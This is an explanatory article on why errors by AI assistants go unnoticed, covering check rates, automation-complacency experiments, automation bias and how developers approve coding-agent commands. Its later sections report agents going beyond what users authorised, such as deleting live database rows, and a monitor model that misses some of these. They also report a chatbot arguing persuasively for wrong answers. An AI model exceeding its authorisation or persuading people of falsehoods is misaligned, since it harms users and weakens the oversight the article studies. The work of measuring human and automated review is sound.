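# Detecting unreliability in AI assistants when users rarely check outputs

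## How errors go unseen when nobody checks

AI assistants, which use large language models to answer questions, write documents and code, and carry out tasks, make mistakes, many of which are hard to see. A summary may leave out a condition, a program may run but add up the wrong column, or a citation may look right but refer to a source that doesn't exist. A silent error is a wrong output that looks finished and gives no sign of failure. Finding one takes effort, and people often use an assistant to save effort, so they may notice only a small fraction of the errors that occur. An assistant can therefore have a good reputation despite a high error rate.

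### The undetected error rate

Three quantities determine how many errors go unseen. The error rate, *p*, is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The check rate, *v*, is the share of outputs that someone examines. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of errors in examined outputs that the examiner finds. It falls below 100% when the examiner skims, gets tired or does not know the subject well enough.

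Suppose that checks fall at random, so that a wrong output is as likely to get a check as a right one. Of all the wrong outputs, a share *v* then comes before an examiner, who finds a share *d* of those. The share of errors that someone finds is *vd*, and the share that nobody finds is 1 − *vd*. Multiplying by the error rate gives the undetected error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass without anyone noticing:

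undetected error rate = *p*(1 − *vd*)

Suppose a firm gives an assistant 1,000 tasks and it gets 5% of them wrong, making 50 errors. Staff check a random 10% of the outputs and catch 40% of the errors they see. On average, they see 5 errors and catch 2, leaving 48 undetected. The undetected error rate is therefore 4.8% of all outputs, only slightly below the total error rate of 5%.

But the firm knows of only two errors in 1,000 tasks, or 0.2%. Dividing the two errors by the 100 outputs that staff examined gives 2%, which is still less than half the true rate because staff missed three other errors in those outputs. Dividing 2% by the catch rate of 40% gives the true 5%, but the firm can only learn its catch rate by having someone more thorough check the same outputs again.

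Because *v* and *d* are multiplied together, raising one achieves little while the other stays low. If the staff double their checks to 20% of outputs, they find 4 errors and 46 pass. If they catch every error in the outputs they check but still check only 10%, 45 pass. If they check every output but still catch only 40% of the errors, 30 pass.

Trends in the number of errors found can also mislead. Suppose the staff grow comfortable with the assistant and halve their checks to 5%. They then find one error instead of two, which looks like progress even though the assistant is as unreliable as before. (Monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant is called automation complacency, which psychologists first studied in flight simulators.) If the assistant also improves, making 25 errors instead of 50, the staff find one error in every 2,000 tasks. That is a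 quarter of the original rate, but the number of undetected errors has only halved.

### Complaints and ratings

A company that offers an assistant to the public learns about errors largely from complaints and from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. For a complaint to reach the company, someone must notice a mistake and then bother to report it. If one in ten people who notice a mistake report it, the firm in the example sends in one complaint for every 5,000 tasks, which contain 250 errors.

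Real ratings are about as scarce as this suggests. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations with it and rated about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The paper attributes this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. Some users do not know they can give feedback. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, 34.6% of those who explained why they had sent no feedback were unaware of the option, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. Only 78 people answered that question, so the percentages are rough.

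Ratings are scarce, and the few that users give reflect how they felt about the answer rather than whether it was correct. Nam and colleagues also tried reading the tone of developers' follow-up messages, which gave a signal on about 8% of turns. They warn that tone also measures perception, because a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. A silent error is by definition plausible but subtly wrong, so users can give it a thumbs-up.

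There is some evidence that users can approve more of conversations that are less reliable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. The paper also counted users who visibly acted on false beliefs or voiced regret, but treats this count as a lower bound because people who follow bad advice and later regret it may never return to the conversation to say so.

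Complaints are still useful for repairing an assistant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they had user feedback. But feedback is a poor basis for estimating how often the assistant fails, because nobody knows what share of errors users report.

### Checking only what looks wrong

The formula assumed random checks, but people check answers that seem odd and accept ones that read well. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey by a security software company, found that 47.3% of users do not question a response further if it sounds right. When the decision to check depends on how an output looks, the checked outputs don't represent the rest, and an error rate calculated from them is inaccurate. This is called verification bias, a term from research on medical tests, where doctors tend to send only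 patients with a positive result for a confirming examination, so the cases the test missed are rarely found.

The bias can make the estimated error rate too high or too low. Suppose the staff in the example of 1,000 tasks with 50 errors again check 100 outputs, but this time choose the 100 that look most suspicious. If their suspicion is a fairly good guide, those outputs might contain 20 of the 50 errors. At a 40% catch rate, the staff find 8 errors, four times as many as with the same number of random checks, and the other 42 pass. But these checks greatly overestimate the error rate. Finding 8 errors in 100 outputs suggests a rate of 8%, and correcting for the catch rate raises the estimate to 20%, while the true rate is 5%.

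Now suppose that all 50 errors are silent, and the 100 outputs that seem odd to the staff are only oddly phrased. The staff find none of the errors, and the assistant appears flawless.

The general form of the formula replaces *v* with the check rate among wrong outputs only, which may be higher or lower than the overall check rate. Nobody can calculate this rate from the checked outputs alone, because it also depends on how many unchecked outputs are wrong. Checking outputs that look suspicious is a sensible way to find errors, but measuring how many there are requires an audit sample, a set of outputs chosen by a known rule and checked carefully, whatever they look like.

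### How often people check

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (February 2026). The company used a language model to classify 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January, recording whether each showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. Users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, questioned the model's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%.

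The figures were lower in the about one in eight conversations where the assistant produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for outputs such as documents, programs and interactive tools.

| Behaviour in the conversation | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| User clarifies the goal | 64% | 49.3% |
| User specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| User identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21% |
| User questions the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
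| User checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People put more effort into telling the assistant what they wanted and less into checking what it produced. Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Work that looks finished may invite less scrutiny, factual precision may matter less in tasks such as designing an interface, and users may test the output where the company cannot see it, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The last is quite plausible for programs, since running a program is the natural way to check it.

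The 8.7% figure counts conversations, each of which may hold many outputs, and misses any check a user made silently or in another window, so it isn't the rate at which users check outputs. The sample may also overstate checking, because it left out exchanges without several back-and-forths, and Anthropic thinks its users lean towards early adopters who are already comfortable with AI. Within the sample, users questioned the AI's reasoning in only 3.2% of conversations where they never asked for a revision, compared with 17.9% of those where they did.

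Direct surveys have produced conflicting results. F-Secure polled 1,500 people, including some who do not use chatbots. Resume Now, which sells a CV-building tool, surveyed American workers, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reported the results. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* covered a poll of students by two institutes at King's College London. The AI company UnlikelyAI ran a survey about British workplaces, and the recruitment news site Onrec published its figures.

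| Sponsor | Respondents | Answer on checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | Chatbot users, US and UK, April 2026 | 29.9% check regularly, 34.6% sometimes, 35.5% rarely or never | F-Secure |
| Resume Now | Over 1,000 employed US adults, April 2026 | 35% rarely or only occasionally review output before using it | CPA Practice Advisor |
| King's College London | University students | 15% always verify, 28% usually, 19% rarely or never | Times Higher Education |
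| UnlikelyAI | UK employees | 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI, 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing its output | Onrec |

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. The two figures near 35% are not directly comparable, because "only occasionally" in one survey overlaps with "sometimes" in the other, and F-Secure's own summary ties its figure to answers that sound confident. UnlikelyAI's respondents were estimating the habits of employees across their organisation, and their two and a half hours include time spent redoing bad work after a check has found it. In August 2026, *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) carried the headline that 97% of workers put human judgment first. This is compatible with the April finding because it concerns where people begin, and a worker can begin with their own judgment, turn to an assistant and still not check the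 result.

The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the results, because a finding that people cannot rely on ordinary chatbots could help a security company or an AI vendor sell its products. The King's College poll has no such interest behind it, and it reports the lowest share of people who rarely or never check. But its respondents are students, which may explain the low share better than the lack of a commercial interest.

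A deeper problem with self-reports is that people may overstate how often they check, because they know that checking is the right answer. Among F-Secure's users, 89.5% said that verification was fully or mostly their own responsibility, yet only 29.9% said they did it regularly. In a survey of 2,037 American workers by the software company WalkMe, covered by Fortune (2026), 32.5% admitted to having passed off AI-generated work as their own. Someone who hides this from a manager may well also exaggerate their checking in a survey.

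Even if people answer honestly, a survey measures the share of people who check, whereas the formula uses the share of outputs that are checked. People who use assistants for more kinds of task seem to check less. In the F-Secure data, 41.4% of those who use chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never check, compared with 25.8% of those who use them for only a few. If the first group also produces more outputs per person, which seems likely, the share of outputs that are checked is lower than the share of people who say they check.

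Respondents also differ in what they count as a check. Most of F-Secure's users who check look online, but one in five asks the same chatbot again, which still has whatever weakness caused the error. Asking again raises *v* but barely increases *d*.

Observing people as they work avoids some of these problems, but the samples are small. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers using assistants for their own tasks, without telling them beforehand that the study was about verification. They identified seven factors that influenced whether a participant checked an answer, and several often applied at once. None of the participants who used Google's Gemini used its built-in double-check function, although they had professional reasons to care about sources.

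### Who is answerable for the check

How often people check also depends on what their employer asks for. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them retail workers. In the first, participants played marketing staff who had to accept or reject four AI-generated posts for a clothing shop. Two were accurate, one wrongly said the shop never closed, and one promised free shipping on all orders although the brief set a $50 minimum. Some participants read that they must verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check would do and the posts could go straight to the client.

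Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent, and the more complacent ones were more likely to accept the two false posts. Complacency did not affect how they treated the accurate posts. The experiment with retail workers showed the same pattern, and workers with more years in the trade were no less susceptible. In a later experiment on refund requests, the effect was strongest when the task was complicated and the workload was heavy.

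Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* summarised the study as finding that no one pays attention to the errors. The study more specifically claims that people neglect to validate AI output mainly because nobody holds them to account for monitoring it. "Mainly" is probably too strong, because the analyses relied on how accountable participants said they felt, which may reflect personality as well as the instructions. The statistical model in the first experiment also explained only 7% of the variation in complacency. The scenarios were invented, so they do not show how often service workers check AI output in an ordinary week.

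No source here supplies a true check rate, but the gap between the sources makes only a small difference for the firm with 50 errors. With the catch rate kept at 40%, about 48 errors pass if Anthropic's 8.7% is treated as the check rate, and 44 pass if F-Secure's 29.9% is used instead.

The ten cases below give evidence for these quantities from particular settings. They show why people stop checking and how a modest number of careful checks can reveal an error rate. They also cover when that rate means an assistant should decline a task, and how rare its failures must be as the stakes and the volume of work grow.

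## Flight-simulator experiments on automation complacency

People who work alongside a machine that is usually right tend to watch it less, even when they know it makes mistakes. By the early 1990s, automation had taken over much of a pilot's routine work, and NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents had a category for "complacency", though researchers had not agreed on how to define it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures.

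### The 1993 experiment

The paper covers two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in more detail what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

Each participant had three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. They kept the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by pumping it from supply tanks, using pumps that sometimes cut out. They also had to oversee four temperature and pressure gauges, which an automated system also monitored.

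In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions each pushed a gauge's pointer away from the centre. The monitor usually detected the malfunction, in which case a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the monitor missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice that the pointer had moved and press a key. If the participant didn't respond, the malfunction disappeared after ten seconds and left no sign that it had happened.

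The researchers told participants to concentrate on the target and the fuel because the gauges were automated. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

Some participants had a monitor with constant reliability. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5%) for half of these participants and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. The remaining participants had a monitor that alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the constant monitor to make people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and hold that view more firmly if the device keeps behaving the same way.

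The results fitted this prediction. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they practised without automation. The difference in their detection rates was not statistically significant in the first block but was significant in every later one. After the fourth block, participants with the varying monitor were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate stayed low among those with the constant monitor. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the monitor off to imitate a total breakdown. The constant group then improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the varying group.

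More surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the constant monitor was the good one or the bad one. Over the 100 minutes before the breakdown, the bad one missed 70 malfunctions and the good one missed 20, yet people caught a similar share of the missed malfunctions in both cases. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites another study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

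The 1993 paper also tested people whose only task was to oversee the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the monitor's reliability was constant or varied. To catch a failure, a participant has to look at the gauge in time (*v* in the formula above) and then recognise that the pointer is off centre (*d*). The people with only one task did both, so faults were easy to recognise, and the participants with three tasks must have missed them mainly because they did not look at the gauges in time.

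### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier research. Manual and automated tasks compete for people's limited attention. If people neglect a joystick task, the target immediately drifts. An automated task usually goes well whether or not anyone is watching, so people shift some attention from it to the joystick task. When nothing bad follows, that encourages them to shift a little more.

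The simulator shows why complacency is hard to reverse. Participants who missed a fault saw a green light and, ten seconds later, four normal gauges, just as they would have if the monitor had been working perfectly. Their own misses therefore looked like further evidence that the monitor didn't need supervision.

Eye-tracking studies support the account. Merritt and colleagues describe work in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the automated part of the screen than operators who caught them. Two research teams moved the automated display to the middle of the screen, but this did not solve the problem. This suggests that people can miss information in front of them if their minds are on another task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes how an Eastern Airlines crew lost their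 aircraft because they were preoccupied with a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already given reasons, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), to doubt that people would monitor well if they were relieved of their other work. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask the person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. This leaves people watching for rare faults over long periods, which they are particularly bad at. Automation also takes away the practice they would need to judge the machine's work or take over from it.

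The good results in the single-task condition do not contradict Bainbridge, because those sessions lasted half an hour and a gauge went wrong more than once a minute. Real automation fails far less often, and people watch it for much longer. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies that found people cannot sustain attention efficiently for hours. They also describe a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when the pilots had no interaction with the system. The pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead, so the attention that automation frees does not necessarily go to other work.

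Some recent evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about lost practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the software. But the study had no control group, and a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

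Most people who use an AI assistant are more like the participants with three tasks than those with one. They hand over a job so they can do something else, then divide their attention between that work and the assistant's output. The same may be true of developers when a coding agent interrupts them to ask for permission.

### When not checking is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this line of research in 2000. They argued that calling an operator complacent amounts to blaming the operator for missing a signal, and that a missed signal does not prove the operator was monitoring badly. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, uses their argument to question whether the word belongs in accident investigations.

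In the simulator, a missed fault was visible for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would therefore miss about half of the faults, however alert they were, and glancing more often would have left less time for the target and fuel tasks. Inferring complacency from a missed fault alone is circular, so a researcher must work out how often the person should look and show that they look less often than that.

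The best checking rate may also be very low. Suppose that a check costs *c* and that an error which gets through costs *L*. A check prevents that loss only if the output is wrong, which has probability *p*, and the examiner notices, which has probability *d*. It is therefore worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In the firm from the previous section, the assistant gets 5% of its tasks wrong and staff catch 40% of the errors they see. Suppose a check takes five minutes and costs $5 in wages. If an undetected error costs $100, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.4 × $100 = $2, so staff are right not to check. A check breaks even when an error costs $250. If an error costs $1,000, a check prevents an average loss of $20 and is well worth making.

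As Merritt and colleagues note, Parasuraman and Manzey themselves accepted that moving attention away from a reliable machine may be rational. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate the best way of dividing attention, and used data from an earlier experiment to assess how efficiently participants monitored. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. In this model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the calculation for the firm, a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Whether an operator counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model is used as the standard.

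The 1993 experiment partly answers the objection that participants with the constant monitor neglected the gauges in order to do better elsewhere. If they had, they should have been better at tracking the target or managing the fuel, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either task. Participants with the varying monitor caught many more of the malfunctions it missed, although the two kinds of monitor missed the same number on average. A monitor that keeps changing may give people more reason to keep looking, but that doesn't explain why people would ignore one that misses 7 of 16 malfunctions in every block.

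A more general reply is that the calculation requires an error rate, which people who seldom check don't know. If an error costs $1,000 and the firm takes the 0.2% that its staff found as the assistant's error rate, it will calculate that a check prevents an average loss of 80 cents, and it will stop checking. The true average is $20. Not checking may be the right policy for a machine of known reliability, but it also removes the evidence that would show when the policy had become wrong.

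The person who decides whether to check may also not bear the loss. An employee spends the five minutes, while the employer or a client pays the $1,000. Skipping the check can then be rational for the employee even if it is bad for everyone else. This fits Le and Kunz's finding that people were more complacent when they felt less accountable.

### From gauges to AI advice

Anyone who looked at a gauge in the simulator could see that the pointer was off centre. AI systems' errors are often much harder to recognise, so people may look at a wrong output and still accept it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. In the formula, automation bias lowers the catch rate *d*, whereas the distracted participants in the simulator had a low check rate *v*.

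A well-known example is a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

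| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers had to rate every image, so the check rate was in effect 100%. If a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, the inexperienced readers caught about 20% of the errors. Since 30% of the suggestions were wrong, about 24% of all suggestions were wrong and went uncorrected by the inexperienced readers, compared with about 16% for the very experienced readers.

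These figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists make mistakes at work, because real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Correct suggestions may also have raised the figures in the middle column, so the drop doesn't measure how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone. But the drop shows that even specialists who examine every case can be a weak safeguard.

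Another study in the same review more closely resembles the simulator experiments. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers found a median of 39% of cancers, compared with 71% when they worked without it. They seem to have taken the missing prompt, like the green "OK" light, as a sign that there was nothing to find. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

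People also follow bad advice from other people. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. An experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, did find a difference, which depended on the type of error. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers saw a piece of student work with a deliberately incorrect grade and read that either a fellow teacher or an AI system had given it.

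Teachers corrected overly generous grades at similar rates whatever the source, but they were substantially less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. If so, an overall catch rate can hide large differences between types of error, because reviewers let through errors that fit their idea of how a good machine behaves.

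It is not obvious which reviewers are the safest. Experience helped the radiologists but did not fully protect them, and it made no difference among Le and Kunz's retail workers. In the Greek experiment, teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Training may not solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

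### Learning from feedback

The studies of medical and school staff measured single encounters or short sessions, so they don't show whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In the first, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could.

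In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, on a question that the student had been unsure about. After each conversation, the students gave a final answer and learned which answer was correct.

They learned from this, but not enough. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Students in the last group knew their chatbot was unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had said something incorrect at 5.6 on average. But in the final conversation they had only its arguments to judge by, and across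 all three groups those arguments were no less persuasive when they were false.

A second experiment left out the feedback, and the effect of the chatbot's record disappeared. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as equally persuasive. The 21% is much lower than the 61% in the first experiment, probably because some of the later experiments ended with questions that people had answered confidently.

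The chatbot was told to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually are not, and the students could not look anything up. Real products are also not wrong every time. In one respect, though, this difference makes the result without feedback more worrying, because if people cannot tell an assistant that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely to notice one that is wrong 5% of the time.

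The study also found that people tended to rely heavily on the chatbots from the start, whereas complacency about the simulator's gauges grew over the first 20 minutes or so. Reliance on the chatbots fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. If users of AI assistants behave the same way, they may never have an early period of careful checking in which they could learn how reliable the assistant is.

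Such evidence is scarce in everyday use. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask assistants about things they don't already know. The consequences of bad financial or career advice may take years to appear, and even then other causes may explain them. An employer can supply some of the missing feedback by planting known errors among the outputs and telling people which ones they missed.

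## Developers approving and reviewing the work of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI assistant that writes code and acts on a developer's computer. To complete a task such as fixing a bug, it reads and edits files, runs programs and installs software, often over many steps. The developer can check this work when the agent asks permission to act, or afterwards by reading and testing the finished code. Both checks matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Researchers have planted errors at both points and measured how many of the errors people find.

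### Permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the action an agent is about to take, usually as the text of a command, and the agent waits until the developer approves or rejects it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked the user for permission by default, although both also appeared to use AI to review some actions.

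According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, while someone who never read them would approve 100%. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than, say, a command that lists the files in a folder. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach.

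Developers' own accounts suggest that they pay little attention to many approval prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, who could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

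Developers who read an approval prompt may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a script shows the script's name but not which files it will change. The paper covers only reports of damage, so it can't show how often approvals go wrong.

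Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant.

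Developers who knew about the risks didn't report more caution either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't rule out that developers who follow security news are more honest about their habits.

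### A test with planted commands

Anthropic wanted to know whether an automated check could replace these prompts. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user sees far fewer requests. Before making this the default on several of its plans in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

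The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the check both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
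| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would have raised the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. Testers caught few commands overall, and an even smaller share of the 116 that the check missed. They stopped 6 of those, whereas a catch rate of 13.6% would have stopped about 16. A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses, and here the two tended to miss the same commands.

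The 13.6% combines the check rate and the catch rate, because the study can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and saw nothing wrong. The commands were clearly dangerous, so most of the testers who missed the danger probably hadn't read them. That would also fit the flight-simulator results, in which people spotted faults easily when they had nothing else to do.

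Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. After a long run of harmless approvals, people may well learn that reading is a waste of time. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

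The study has other limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement promoting it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful.

A comparison of blocked commands also ignores false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both false alarms and misses. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. It may be higher than the 11% miss rate on the planted commands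 because real overreach is less obvious than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or rejected each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. The prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions should have been refused, and the decisions took under three minutes in all, so participants had little time to become complacent. Some of the approvals were also hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the share blocked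 to about 68%.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

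This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if harm was equally common in both modes.

Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers rely on. This advice is consistent with the tester study, which measured people clicking through routine prompts, not examining a single change they knew was risky. But even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands, so the advice helps only if reviewers read much more closely than the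 testers did.

### Silent defects in finished code

A developer who approves every action may still find mistakes in the code afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed visibly in another and contained a silent defect in the third. Participants' code had to pass automated tests before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

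In one task, the agent wrote a function to total the charges on gym members' accounts. The code passed the tests, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, and most learned that they had submitted incorrect code. One said afterwards that the results made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly.

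Participants were no more likely to check the code in the second round, but they were better at choosing what to check and at understanding the results.

| Participant's progress on the silent-defect task | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
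| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

After accounting for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found statistically significant improvements only in recognising and fixing defects. Practice may explain part of the gain, since no comparison group completed both rounds without feedback.

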